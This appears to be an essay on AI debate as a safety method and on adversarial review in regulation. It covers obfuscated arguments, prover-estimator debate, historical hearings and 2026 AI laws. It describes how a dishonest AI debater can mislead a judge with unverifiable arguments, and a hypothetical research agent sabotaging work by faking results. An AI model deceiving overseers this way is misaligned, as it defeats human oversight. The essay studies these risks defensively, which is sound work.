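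Alice can split each step in two with another sealed coin, which gives her four steps, then eight, and exactly one is false each time. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, and any step the judge picks has a better than 99% chance of being true.

An argument about coins would convince nobody, so a skilled liar replaces the coins with statements that sound like something an honest debater would say. Each statement is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Once she has made enough of them, her argument probably relies on a few false ones that neither side can identify. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could build such arguments for every physics question in their experiments. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't show how common the problem would be among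 strong AI systems.

None of the evidence rules would exclude such an argument. Each step is short, relevant and almost certainly true.

Random checking doesn't help much either. If an argument has 100 steps, all of which have to hold, and one is false but nobody knows which, a judge with time to check five steps at random will find the false one 5% of the time. She would need to check 50 for an even chance. If 20 of the 100 steps were false, five checks would find at least one of them 68% of the time.

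If all five steps the judge checks are true, she has learned very little about whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose she at first thought the argument was as likely to be sound as to contain one false step. A sound argument always passes the five checks, but a flawed one also passes 95% of the time. Her confidence that the argument is sound should therefore rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

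Debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, fails here. Alice can produce the lie with little effort, while Bob can refute it only by finding a fault that Alice couldn't find herself. He can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the accusation doesn't help the judge tell the two cases apart.

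Honest arguments are often long too, so judges can't simply distrust long ones. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest answers to their physics problems, some reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. An experienced engineer may see at a glance that a support is too thin, but to convince a layperson she has to replace that experience with many small steps, and an error in any one of them could undermine the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check thoroughly, or if its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

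### Writing everything out

One reply makes the debaters do the thorough checking. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, it works roughly like this:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads all of it and names a step that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step, and the result decides the debate.

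In a 100-step argument, Bob checks all 100 steps and the judge checks one. The method is "doubly efficient" because the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets, and the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem alone would take. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The requirement to write everything out defeats obfuscation. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number has no factors, though a reliable test shows that it does. Under the older rules, she could say that there were no factors below some point and none above it, and Bob wouldn't know which half to challenge. Now she has to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take too long for any computer.

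The same requirement also rules out many honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could check is too long to produce. For a large program, the programmer would have to explain in advance how and why every part of the code works. The method also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

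Later work has measured how little the judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly. A bit is a single 0 or 1. Suppose Alice writes out a computation with 1,024 tiny steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. Bob names the step that he says is wrong, which takes ten bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads those ten bits, then reads the result of that step and its two inputs. That makes 13 bits. For a computation with *s* steps, the number is

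log₂(*s*) + 3

The judge needs to read about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 for a trillion. She can't decide with many fewer, because each bit she reads can at most double the number of places her decision depends on. If all *n* bits of a question matter, she has to read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can decide in theory, needs at most some fixed multiple of log₂(*n*).

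The result is encouraging about the judge's workload, but it doesn't answer Barnes and Christiano's objection. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. It also measures that workload in bits read, and reading a bit is much easier than deciding whether an inspector's report is trustworthy.

### Estimating where the fault might be

Another reply accepts that Bob may never find the fault. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

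1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's estimates will contradict each other or the final human judgement. She loses points when she gets the direction wrong.

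Bob wins against the flawed 100-step argument if neither side can locate the flaw. He can say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice then has to show that he is wrong about a particular step, but she doesn't know which step is false either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob gave that step a 99% chance of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by challenging it.

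Now suppose that Alice's 100 steps are all true and Bob is the liar. He can give the same answer. His estimate for each step is again off by only one point, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. The paper calls an argument "ρ-stable" if, whenever each step has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is false. If the conclusion depends on what most studies found and two-thirds support it, ρ is only 4. Bob would then have to doubt each supporting study by 25 percentage points to deny the conclusion, which gives Alice a large error to point to.

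The guarantee also depends on other assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, not just the original question. Bob's work can grow very rapidly with the number of smaller claims in a single round, so Alice has to spread a long argument over several rounds, with a few claims in each. Bob's success is an average over many questions, and his strategy may depend on how Alice plays. According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier version's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.

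The mathematics impressed Barnes, but she didn't think it solved her problem. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original post, and that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. She had always wanted to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated doesn't do that. Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for debate. He also said that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, so the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob. A regulator's AI reviewer might well be that much weaker than a developer's newest system.

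*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and works out its limits. Bob can now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

Suppose a judge will believe that a type of weld is safe if most of 99 studies support it. Alice says 66 do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, so one random check has about a 25% chance of finding an error, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. If she claims only 50, a single false one could change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can have her argument thrown out instead.

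Bob doesn't need to know which studies are wrong, and honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't inspect how they decide. If an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, Bob and the judge together would have to check a large share of them to find a single hidden fault, and better rules for black-box protocols won't remove that need.

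Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on a fuzzy judgement at every step and fails if any of those judgements is wrong. That is sensible advice for a question about published studies, but less reassuring for the claim that a program has no dangerous bugs, which is false if there is even one. The 2025 paper suggests supporting such claims with many tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any one of them. But the tests have to be independent. Ten X-rays of the same weld from one badly adjusted machine amount to a single piece of evidence, and a lay judge might not know that they came from the same machine.

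### Deciding without an answer

Courts also hear cases in which nobody can establish the facts, but the judge must still reach a decision. The burden of proof determines which side loses if she remains unsure. In most civil cases the party suing has the burden, so the town loses if the judge thinks the welds are equally likely to have been good or bad. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden and must also meet a much higher standard of proof.

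Prover-estimator debate has a similar rule, under which Bob wins when neither side can find a flaw. The rule determines which mistakes the procedure makes, but it doesn't show where the flaw is or whether there is one.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to approve 100 AI systems, of which 80 are safe and 20 are not. The developer claims that all of them are safe. An opponent proves that 10 of the unsafe systems are dangerous. For 50 of the safe systems, the developer has an argument that the reviewer can check. In the other 40 cases, 30 safe and 10 unsafe, the developer has an argument too long to check and the opponent has only a general suspicion.

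| | The opponent must prove danger | The developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems approved | 80 | 50 |
| Safe systems blocked | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe systems blocked | 10 | 20 |

Putting the burden of proof on the developer raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 30, but nobody releases an unsafe system. This does less harm overall if approving an unsafe system is more than three times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

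The same reasoning shows how sure the reviewer should be. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, *U* the harm from approving an unsafe one and *B* the harm from blocking a safe one. Approval risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*U*, and refusal risks *pB*, so the reviewer should approve only if

*p* > *U*/(*U* + *B*)

If approving an unsafe system is three times as bad as rejecting a safe one, she needs to be more than 75% sure. If it is 99 times as bad, she needs to be more than 99% sure. The earlier judge was 51% sure after five successful checks of a 100-step argument, far short of either standard.

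The burden of proof also affects how developers argue. A developer with a weak case benefits from making it long and hard to follow if the opponent has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. The developers of the 30 blocked systems then have a reason to look for arguments that a reviewer can check. In Shin's model, the burden works because the judge can hold the better-informed side's silence against it. Here, putting the burden on the developer works even if the developer has nothing to hide and doesn't know where the fault is either.

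Very few safe systems may have arguments that a reviewer can check. Requiring developers to prove safety would then block nearly every system, and officials would come under pressure to accept weaker proof.

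## How regulators have used adversarial hearings before AI

In the United States, makers of food additives and nuclear reactors must prove that their products are safe, and outsiders can sometimes contest the proof at a hearing. These hearings help test the fifth premise, that an institution can provide a contest for real systems. Such a contest needs someone to oppose the safety claim, see the evidence and pay for the work, and someone else to decide.

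### A court for scientific facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the most ambitious version in 1967. He thought decisions about technology mixed questions of fact with moral and political ones. Governments usually asked a committee of scientists for advice, but he objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his three remedies: decide the facts separately from the policy, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the result. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. The judges would be scientists, ideally from a neighbouring field, so that they could follow the argument without having already taken a side.

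In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls coming up with much the same idea independently. His judges could decide how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but not how many a society should accept in return for electricity. That limit would exclude many of the problems that Fuller thought unsuitable for judges.

In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member, to plan a trial run of the science court. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as an agency chooses contractors. The National Science Foundation would pay for the first case. The two sides would first list the facts they agreed on and those they disputed. After the hearing, the judges would publish the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and the questions nobody could yet answer.

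Critics attacked nearly every part of the plan. Some said that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would already have an opinion about it. Others said that adversarial procedure was expensive and rewarded winning over finding the truth, or that official verdicts on science would stifle dissent. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions to ask was itself a political judgement. His objection is hard to answer fully, because a science court that ruled only on the footbridge's welds could get every fact right without considering the ground.

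The criticism didn't stop the plan. About 250 people attended a public meeting on it in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a test. Days later Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new White House had other priorities. People later suggested using a science court to settle a dispute over a power line in Minnesota, but neither that court nor the original test was ever held.

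Only a few small trials at universities remained. Mazur refereed the first stages of one about whether high-voltage power lines endangered people's health. The opposing scientists had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements with each other. Mazur sent one side's list of claims to the other, which called them vague and untestable. The first side then rewrote the list, and some disagreements disappeared once the claims were more precise or less extreme. Kantrowitz ran similar hearings on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan.

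Mazur concluded that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, and found that the remaining disagreements were always ones the existing data couldn't resolve. He would therefore drop the judges and have a referee help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. His conclusions are fairly weak evidence, since he was an organiser assessing a handful of campus exercises. A list of disagreements also can't settle what a regulator should do while a question remains open.

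His most useful finding may be that, in every case, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be prodded into taking part. A company that can already sell its product has little to gain from a hearing, so a voluntary system would tend to miss the companies that most need one.

### The aspartame board

In 1974 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame, a sweetener later sold as NutraSweet, for use in dry foods. Two people objected. John Olney was a psychiatry professor who had studied how some amino acids, including one in aspartame, harm animals' brains. James Turner was a lawyer who also represented a consumer group. According to the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), they gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the agency set up a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists. The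 FDA had never used such a board before.

GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the FDA chose the board. The manufacturer G.D. Searle, the objectors, and the FDA's own food bureau each nominated five people, and the acting commissioner picked one from each list. The board's decision would be binding unless the commissioner overturned it.

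Olney made his biggest contribution before the hearing started. While preparing for it in 1978, he went through animal studies in the FDA's files and found 12 brain tumours among 320 rats that had eaten aspartame, and none among 120 that hadn't. His original objection had been about brain damage. The FDA's food bureau disagreed with him about the tumours, but the commissioner at the time added them to the hearing's agenda.

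The hearing took three days in early 1980. The board agreed with Searle and the FDA on brain damage, because a person would have to consume an inconceivable amount of aspartame to reach toxic levels. It sided with Olney on tumours, but the count it considered included one tumour in the rats that hadn't eaten aspartame, which made the evidence a good deal weaker. Without that tumour, there would have been 12, all in dosed rats. If aspartame had no effect, that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With 13 tumours, chance would leave one or none in the undosed group about 9% of the time.

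The board also looked for a link between dose and risk. From the lowest dose to the highest, the four groups had 4, 1, 5 and 2 tumours, which shows no clear pattern. The board then combined the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups. The resulting rates were 3.1% and 4.3%, which the board thought suggested that risk might rise with dose. Searle and the food bureau disagreed. They also argued with Olney over how often brain tumours occur in ordinary rats. He cited studies with a rate below 0.1%, while the bureau cited rates from 0.09% to 5.8% and pointed out problems with the methods in some of the studies he cited. In one, the researchers had used a microscope only on organs that already looked abnormal, so they could have missed tumours.

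In October 1980 the board withdrew aspartame's approval until Searle had done more animal tests. The decision then went to the commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been in office for less than three months. Three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumour question for him didn't think Searle's studies had settled it. UPI (1987) reported that one of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, had called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. Hayes overruled the board on tumours in July 1981 and approved aspartame.

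The law put the burden of proof on Searle, which had to show with "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless. The board and Hayes applied the same standard and reached opposite conclusions. Even when the burden of proof is clear, people can disagree about whether the remaining doubt is reasonable.

GAO found that the FDA had followed its required process and found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes. But GAO didn't assess the science, so its review can't show whether he was right.

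The board also refused the objectors' request to examine how Searle had carried out its studies, saying it couldn't do so in a three-day hearing. That left the matter to the FDA and a group of university pathologists, who had already audited 15 studies and judged the problems they found too small to change the results.

The FDA has hardly used the procedure since. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, counted only two uses. The second concerned the contraceptive Depo-Provera, and in 1984 that board also opposed approval. The rules for such boards, set out in eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979), are still in force, but the commissioner can choose whether to convene one.

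### Nuclear licensing hearings

Nuclear regulators have much more experience with contested hearings. Under American law, anyone whose interests a reactor licence might affect can ask for a hearing. A licensing board, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, decides the case, subject to review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The opponents, called intervenors, are usually local residents, environmental groups or state governments. The board will hear an intervenor's objection only if it is specific and supported by facts or expert opinion.

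Intervenors often face two opponents, the company and the commission's own staff, who have usually concluded that the reactor is safe by the time the board hears evidence. The company and the intervenors each pay for their own lawyers and engineers, and since 1992 Congress has barred the commission from helping intervenors with the cost. An intervenor with a good objection may therefore be unable to afford the expert who could prove it.

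Until 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor hearings were much like trials. Lawyers could question witnesses under oath beforehand and cross-examine them at the hearing. That year, the commission made a simpler procedure the default for most licensing cases. Each party must hand over relevant documents without being asked, and the licensing board questions the witnesses. The parties can suggest questions, but can cross-examine only if the board decides that this is necessary for an adequate record. The parties still choose the issues and most of the evidence, but the board does much of the questioning, as judges do in an inquisitorial court.

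Citizens' groups sued, and in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004) a federal appeals court upheld the new rules. The law on formal hearings guarantees only the cross-examination required for a full and true disclosure of the facts, and the commission had promised to allow that much. The court left room for another challenge if the commission broke its promise.

More recent changes have mainly aimed to speed up the process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set a two-year limit for completing hearings on certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings.

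### Trials of school programmes

In the 1970s, some American education researchers began using adversarial hearings to evaluate school programmes. They doubted that any evaluator could be completely neutral, so they appointed one team to argue for a programme and another against it. Typically, the teams agreed on the issues, pooled their evidence and presented their cases to a panel. Because they shared the evidence, neither team had to find out what documents the other was hiding.

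In 1977 James Popham and Dale Carlson listed objections to adversary evaluation that would also apply to most trials. They argued that the two teams may be unequal in skill, the judges may get it wrong, and someone may manipulate the result. They also argued that the issues are hard to frame, the process costs too much, and its supporters have too much faith in it. Gregg Jackson replied that only the difficulty of framing the issues was a fair criticism, and that Popham and Carlson seemed to expect more of adversary evaluation than of other methods. He was right that an ordinary evaluator can also be wrong or expensive. But adversary evaluation requires paying two teams, so it needs to produce better decisions to justify the extra cost.

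The best-known hearing, held in Washington in 1981, was about minimum competency tests, which pupils in some states had to pass, often to graduate from high school. The National Institute of Education, a federal agency, paid for both teams. Popham, despite his criticisms, led the team in favour of the tests, and George Madaus led the one against them. Barbara Jordan, a former member of Congress, presided for three days. Nobody gave a verdict, because the aim was to clarify the arguments for the public and policymakers. This avoided the risk of a bad verdict but made it almost impossible to tell whether the hearing had improved anyone's decision. Adversary evaluation later fell out of favour.

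### Opposing an application in secret

A company may refuse to show an outside opponent its most sensitive evidence, and publishing some of that evidence could be dangerous. The closest precedent for this problem is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the American government may spy on particular people or run certain surveillance programmes. For most of its history, the court normally heard only from the government.

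In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five outside advocates, called amici, who are eligible for security clearances. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless they find it inappropriate, and can appoint one in other cases. The court can pay amici and let them see the government's application and any other material the judges think relevant. An amicus can't appeal the decision and doesn't represent the person under surveillance, who normally never learns of the case.

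Amici have influenced some important decisions. In 2018 the court heard from them about the FBI's rules for searching messages the government had collected without individual warrants. It ruled that the rules were partly unlawful, and in 2019 a higher court upheld the finding that the FBI had to keep better records of its searches for information about Americans.

The court's record on facts is more worrying. In 2016 and 2017 it approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing an amicus. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An amicus might have asked awkward questions, but much of the missing information was in the FBI's files, and the inspector general found it because he could search them. An advocate who sees only what the applicant submits can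 challenge the reasoning but has little chance of noticing what the applicant left out.

### Evidence on the quality of decisions

None of these institutions decided similar cases with and without an opponent and then checked which decisions were right. The science court never decided a real case, and the hearing on school tests ended without a verdict. The only evidence is a small number of individual cases.

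Later evidence on aspartame mostly supports Hayes. A 2006 study of nearly half a million older Americans found no link between aspartame and brain cancer. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, but on limited evidence that mainly concerned liver cancer. The board may still have decided well, because its job was to judge whether the studies available in 1980 had established safety.

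A hearing on emergency cooling for nuclear reactors is stronger evidence that opponents can improve a decision. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued interim standards for these systems. Local groups challenged the standards in so many licensing cases that the commission held a single national hearing, starting in January 1972. The challengers had help from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearing revealed that some researchers at the government's own laboratories doubted that the standards were good enough. The commission adopted stricter ones at the end of 1973.

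The commission already employed people who knew about the problem, but its official position didn't reflect their doubts. The intervenors had a reason to bring those doubts out, and cross-examination gave them a way. But this is only one case, and the commission might have tightened the standards anyway as research progressed. Nobody can observe how many accidents the change prevented.

Licensing boards have very rarely refused a licence outright. One did in January 1984 because it didn't trust the quality control at the Byron plant in Illinois. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the licensing board approved the plant later that year. The refusal forced the company to give a fuller account of its inspections, but it doesn't show that the plant would otherwise have been unsafe. The rarity of refusals is also hard to interpret, because companies may fix problems when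 they expect a challenge, or intervenors may be too weak to win.

### Evidence on cost and delay

There is more evidence about delay, and the most notorious example is peanut butter. In 1959 the FDA proposed requiring peanut butter to be at least 95% peanuts. It later lowered the figure to 90%, but manufacturers wanted 87%. Federal law let objectors to such a rule demand a formal hearing, with witnesses, cross-examination and a decision based only on the record. A hearing examiner presided, but the FDA made the final decision. The participants included the manufacturers' lawyers and Ruth Desmond, who ran a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers. The transcript was more than 7,700 pages long. The 90% rule survived its last court challenge in 1970, eleven years after the first proposal.

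This way of making rules is called formal rulemaking. ACUS's *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971) reported a general consensus that it had worked poorly at the FDA. The basic problem was that trial procedures were a bad fit for rules that applied to a whole industry. But the FDA had also made the hearings longer than necessary by not using methods other agencies had adopted for cases with many parties.

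ACUS recommended that witnesses submit most of their testimony in writing and that the parties identify their exact disagreements before the hearing. Cross-examination would normally be limited to those disagreements, and parties with the same interests would share a lawyer for it. The FDA would also give the other participants access to more of its files. The lawyers who argued the agency's case would no longer help write its decision. This change was more about fairness than speed, since it would remove an advantage for the agency's side.

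In 1973, the Supreme Court made it much easier for agencies to avoid formal rulemaking, and they now seldom use it. Instead, they usually publish a proposal, invite written comments and respond to the important ones.

Whichever side benefits from the situation during a hearing has a reason to prolong it, and which side that is depends on the case. While the peanut butter case dragged on, manufacturers could keep selling products with fewer peanuts than the FDA wanted, so even a company with a losing argument could gain several years of sales. In the aspartame case, the FDA suspended its approval in December 1975, so Searle couldn't sell the sweetener until the dispute ended.

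The aspartame case also shows that a long dispute can involve a short hearing. According to FDA's timeline, the objectors agreed to a board in November 1975, but it didn't meet until January 1980. The agency had postponed it because investigators had questioned the quality of Searle's studies, and the audits took more than two years. After the three-day hearing, the board took eight months to decide, and the commissioner took another nine to overturn its decision. Most of the delay came from finding out whether the data were reliable, which a careful regulator might have had to do anyway.

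Nuclear hearings can be slow too. The hearing on emergency cooling took more than 100 days and produced over 20,000 pages of transcript. But part of a licensing hearing usually takes place while the commission's staff are still reviewing the application, so the hearing delays the reactor by less time than it lasts. The financial cost is harder to judge in all these cases, because much of it falls on companies and objectors, who don't have to publish what they spend.

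### What the more useful hearings had in common

The aspartame and emergency cooling hearings revealed serious doubts that the agencies' official positions hadn't reflected. The opponents included experts who sincerely believed there was a problem. They also went beyond the official summary of the evidence, Olney by reading the original animal studies and the intervenors by questioning the government's own researchers. The surveillance court's amici may have just as much expertise, but they depend on the judges and the government for access to information.

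The better procedures also made people say precisely what they disagreed about. Mazur's scientists found they disagreed less than they had thought, and licensing boards require specific objections for much the same reason. But narrowing the dispute too early can leave out relevant issues. The aspartame board would never have considered tumours if the FDA had held Olney to his original complaint about brain damage, so an opponent needs some way to add an issue after seeing the evidence.

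The technical bodies mostly did not rely on lay judges. Kantrowitz wanted scientists from neighbouring fields as judges, the aspartame board consisted of three scientists, and nuclear licensing boards normally include technical experts. Their record is therefore weak evidence on whether adversarial argument can make up for a judge's lack of expertise, but better evidence on whether opponents can find problems that a company or agency has missed or played down.

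These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the hearings that uncovered something. In many others, intervenors may have spent years pursuing objections that were wrong. Even so, the successful opponents had advantages that a regulator could provide, such as access to original data and staff, and enough time to study the data. The most obvious gap in the nuclear system is money, because Congress lets intervenors challenge a reactor but forbids the regulator to pay for the expert they may need to do it well.

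## Whether AI law could require adversarial review

People who oppose a new reactor in the United States can ask for a hearing, though they have to pay for their own experts. None of the main AI laws passed by October 2026 gives anyone a similar right before a developer releases a model. Several require some kind of check, but the names of these checks can make them sound more alike than they are.

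### Four kinds of check

The checks differ in who opposes the developer's safety claim, what that person gets to see, who decides, and what can happen as a result.

| | Who opposes | With what access | Before whom | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Nobody | The system's outputs while it is in use | The overseer decides alone | She can override or stop the system |
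| Red teaming | Testers who attack the system | Whatever the developer allows | The developer | The developer chooses what to fix |
| Audit | Nobody | Files, staff and sometimes the system | Whoever receives the report | Depends on the recipient |
| Adversarial review | A challenger with a duty to contest the claim | The developer's evidence | A separate decision-maker | The decision-maker can reject the claim |

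Suppose a town is about to open a new footbridge. Under human oversight, an attendant watches the bridge and closes it if it starts to sway. A red team loads the bridge with sandbags until something cracks, then reports the crack to the builder. An auditor checks whether the builder followed its own welding manual. In an adversarial review, an engineer who has seen the builder's records argues to the council that the bridge shouldn't open, and the builder has to answer her.

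Red teaming looks for ways to make an AI system fail, while adversarial review challenges the developer's claim that the system is safe. After a red team finds a failure, the developer could admit it and still insist that it doesn't matter. The red team has no right to dispute that in front of anyone else.

### Europe's inspectors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, but it doesn't require an opponent to point out the system's errors to the overseer. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone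 systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document "adversarial testing". The term here means red teaming, not courtroom-style argument. The provider arranges the tests, and the article gives no one the right to argue before a third party that they were too easy.

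The European Commission's own powers are stronger. *Article 92* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Providers that refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed procedure would also let the Commission request access to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

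This is an inquisitorial form of inspection. The experts work for the Commission, which also decides what to do about their findings. A separate scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but the panel doesn't then argue a case against the provider. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine, but the Act doesn't guarantee the same chance to an outsider who thinks the Commission has been too lenient.

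### Audits in the American states

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these developers must publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each must also hire an auditor every year.

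The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the auditor reports only on compliance, meaning whether the developer wrote its framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The audit doesn't assess whether the model is safe enough to release.

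The developer chooses the auditor, receives the report and sends the state a redacted copy. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

An opponent can challenge a safety claim only when the state's Attorney General sues a developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the Act forbids. Such a suit would be a real contest before a separate decision-maker, but it would come after the statement and quite possibly after the harm. A developer has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable. The Attorney General may sue but doesn't have to, and nobody else can sue under the Act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer covered by these rules, and at most $3 million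 for later ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's 2025 transparency law both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the enforcement mechanisms in New York, California and Illinois as nearly identical.

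California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set up a system for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do can pay it themselves, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The injured person's lawyer could therefore attack the audit in front of a judge or jury, but this adversarial contest would again come after the harm.

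The second law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to join a public register from 2029. The public can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The auditor gives its audit report to the company it audited, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Congress could replace all this with a national system, but MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation remained stalled. DLA Piper describes one bipartisan draft, the "Great American AI Act", which would have the federal government license auditors for large developers to hire. Licensing would improve the auditors' credentials but would not add an opposing party to the review.

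On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Courts cannot enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company all year should learn more than an auditor who visits annually. But the evaluator also needs someone independent to report to if the company dismisses a warning.

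None of these statutes gives a challenger the right to contest a safety claim before a separate decision-maker prior to a model's release. The American laws don't even require an official decision on release that someone could contest. DLA Piper notes that they focus on transparency and reporting instead of restricting what developers may build or deploy. A developer in Illinois has to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model. A legislature that wanted adversarial review would first have to give some public body the power to block a release.

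### A safety case built on debate

If developers had to prove that a model was safe, they would probably present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, shows what such a case might look like for a system trained by AI debate.

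Their imaginary system is an agent that does AI research for its own developer. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer sends it a question, lets it run for perhaps 12 hours and gets back something like a research paper, which might have taken a person a week or two. Then the developer resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

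1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone could.
2. An agent that plays the game that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the developer keeps debating the agent's work and retraining it.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't do unacceptable harm.

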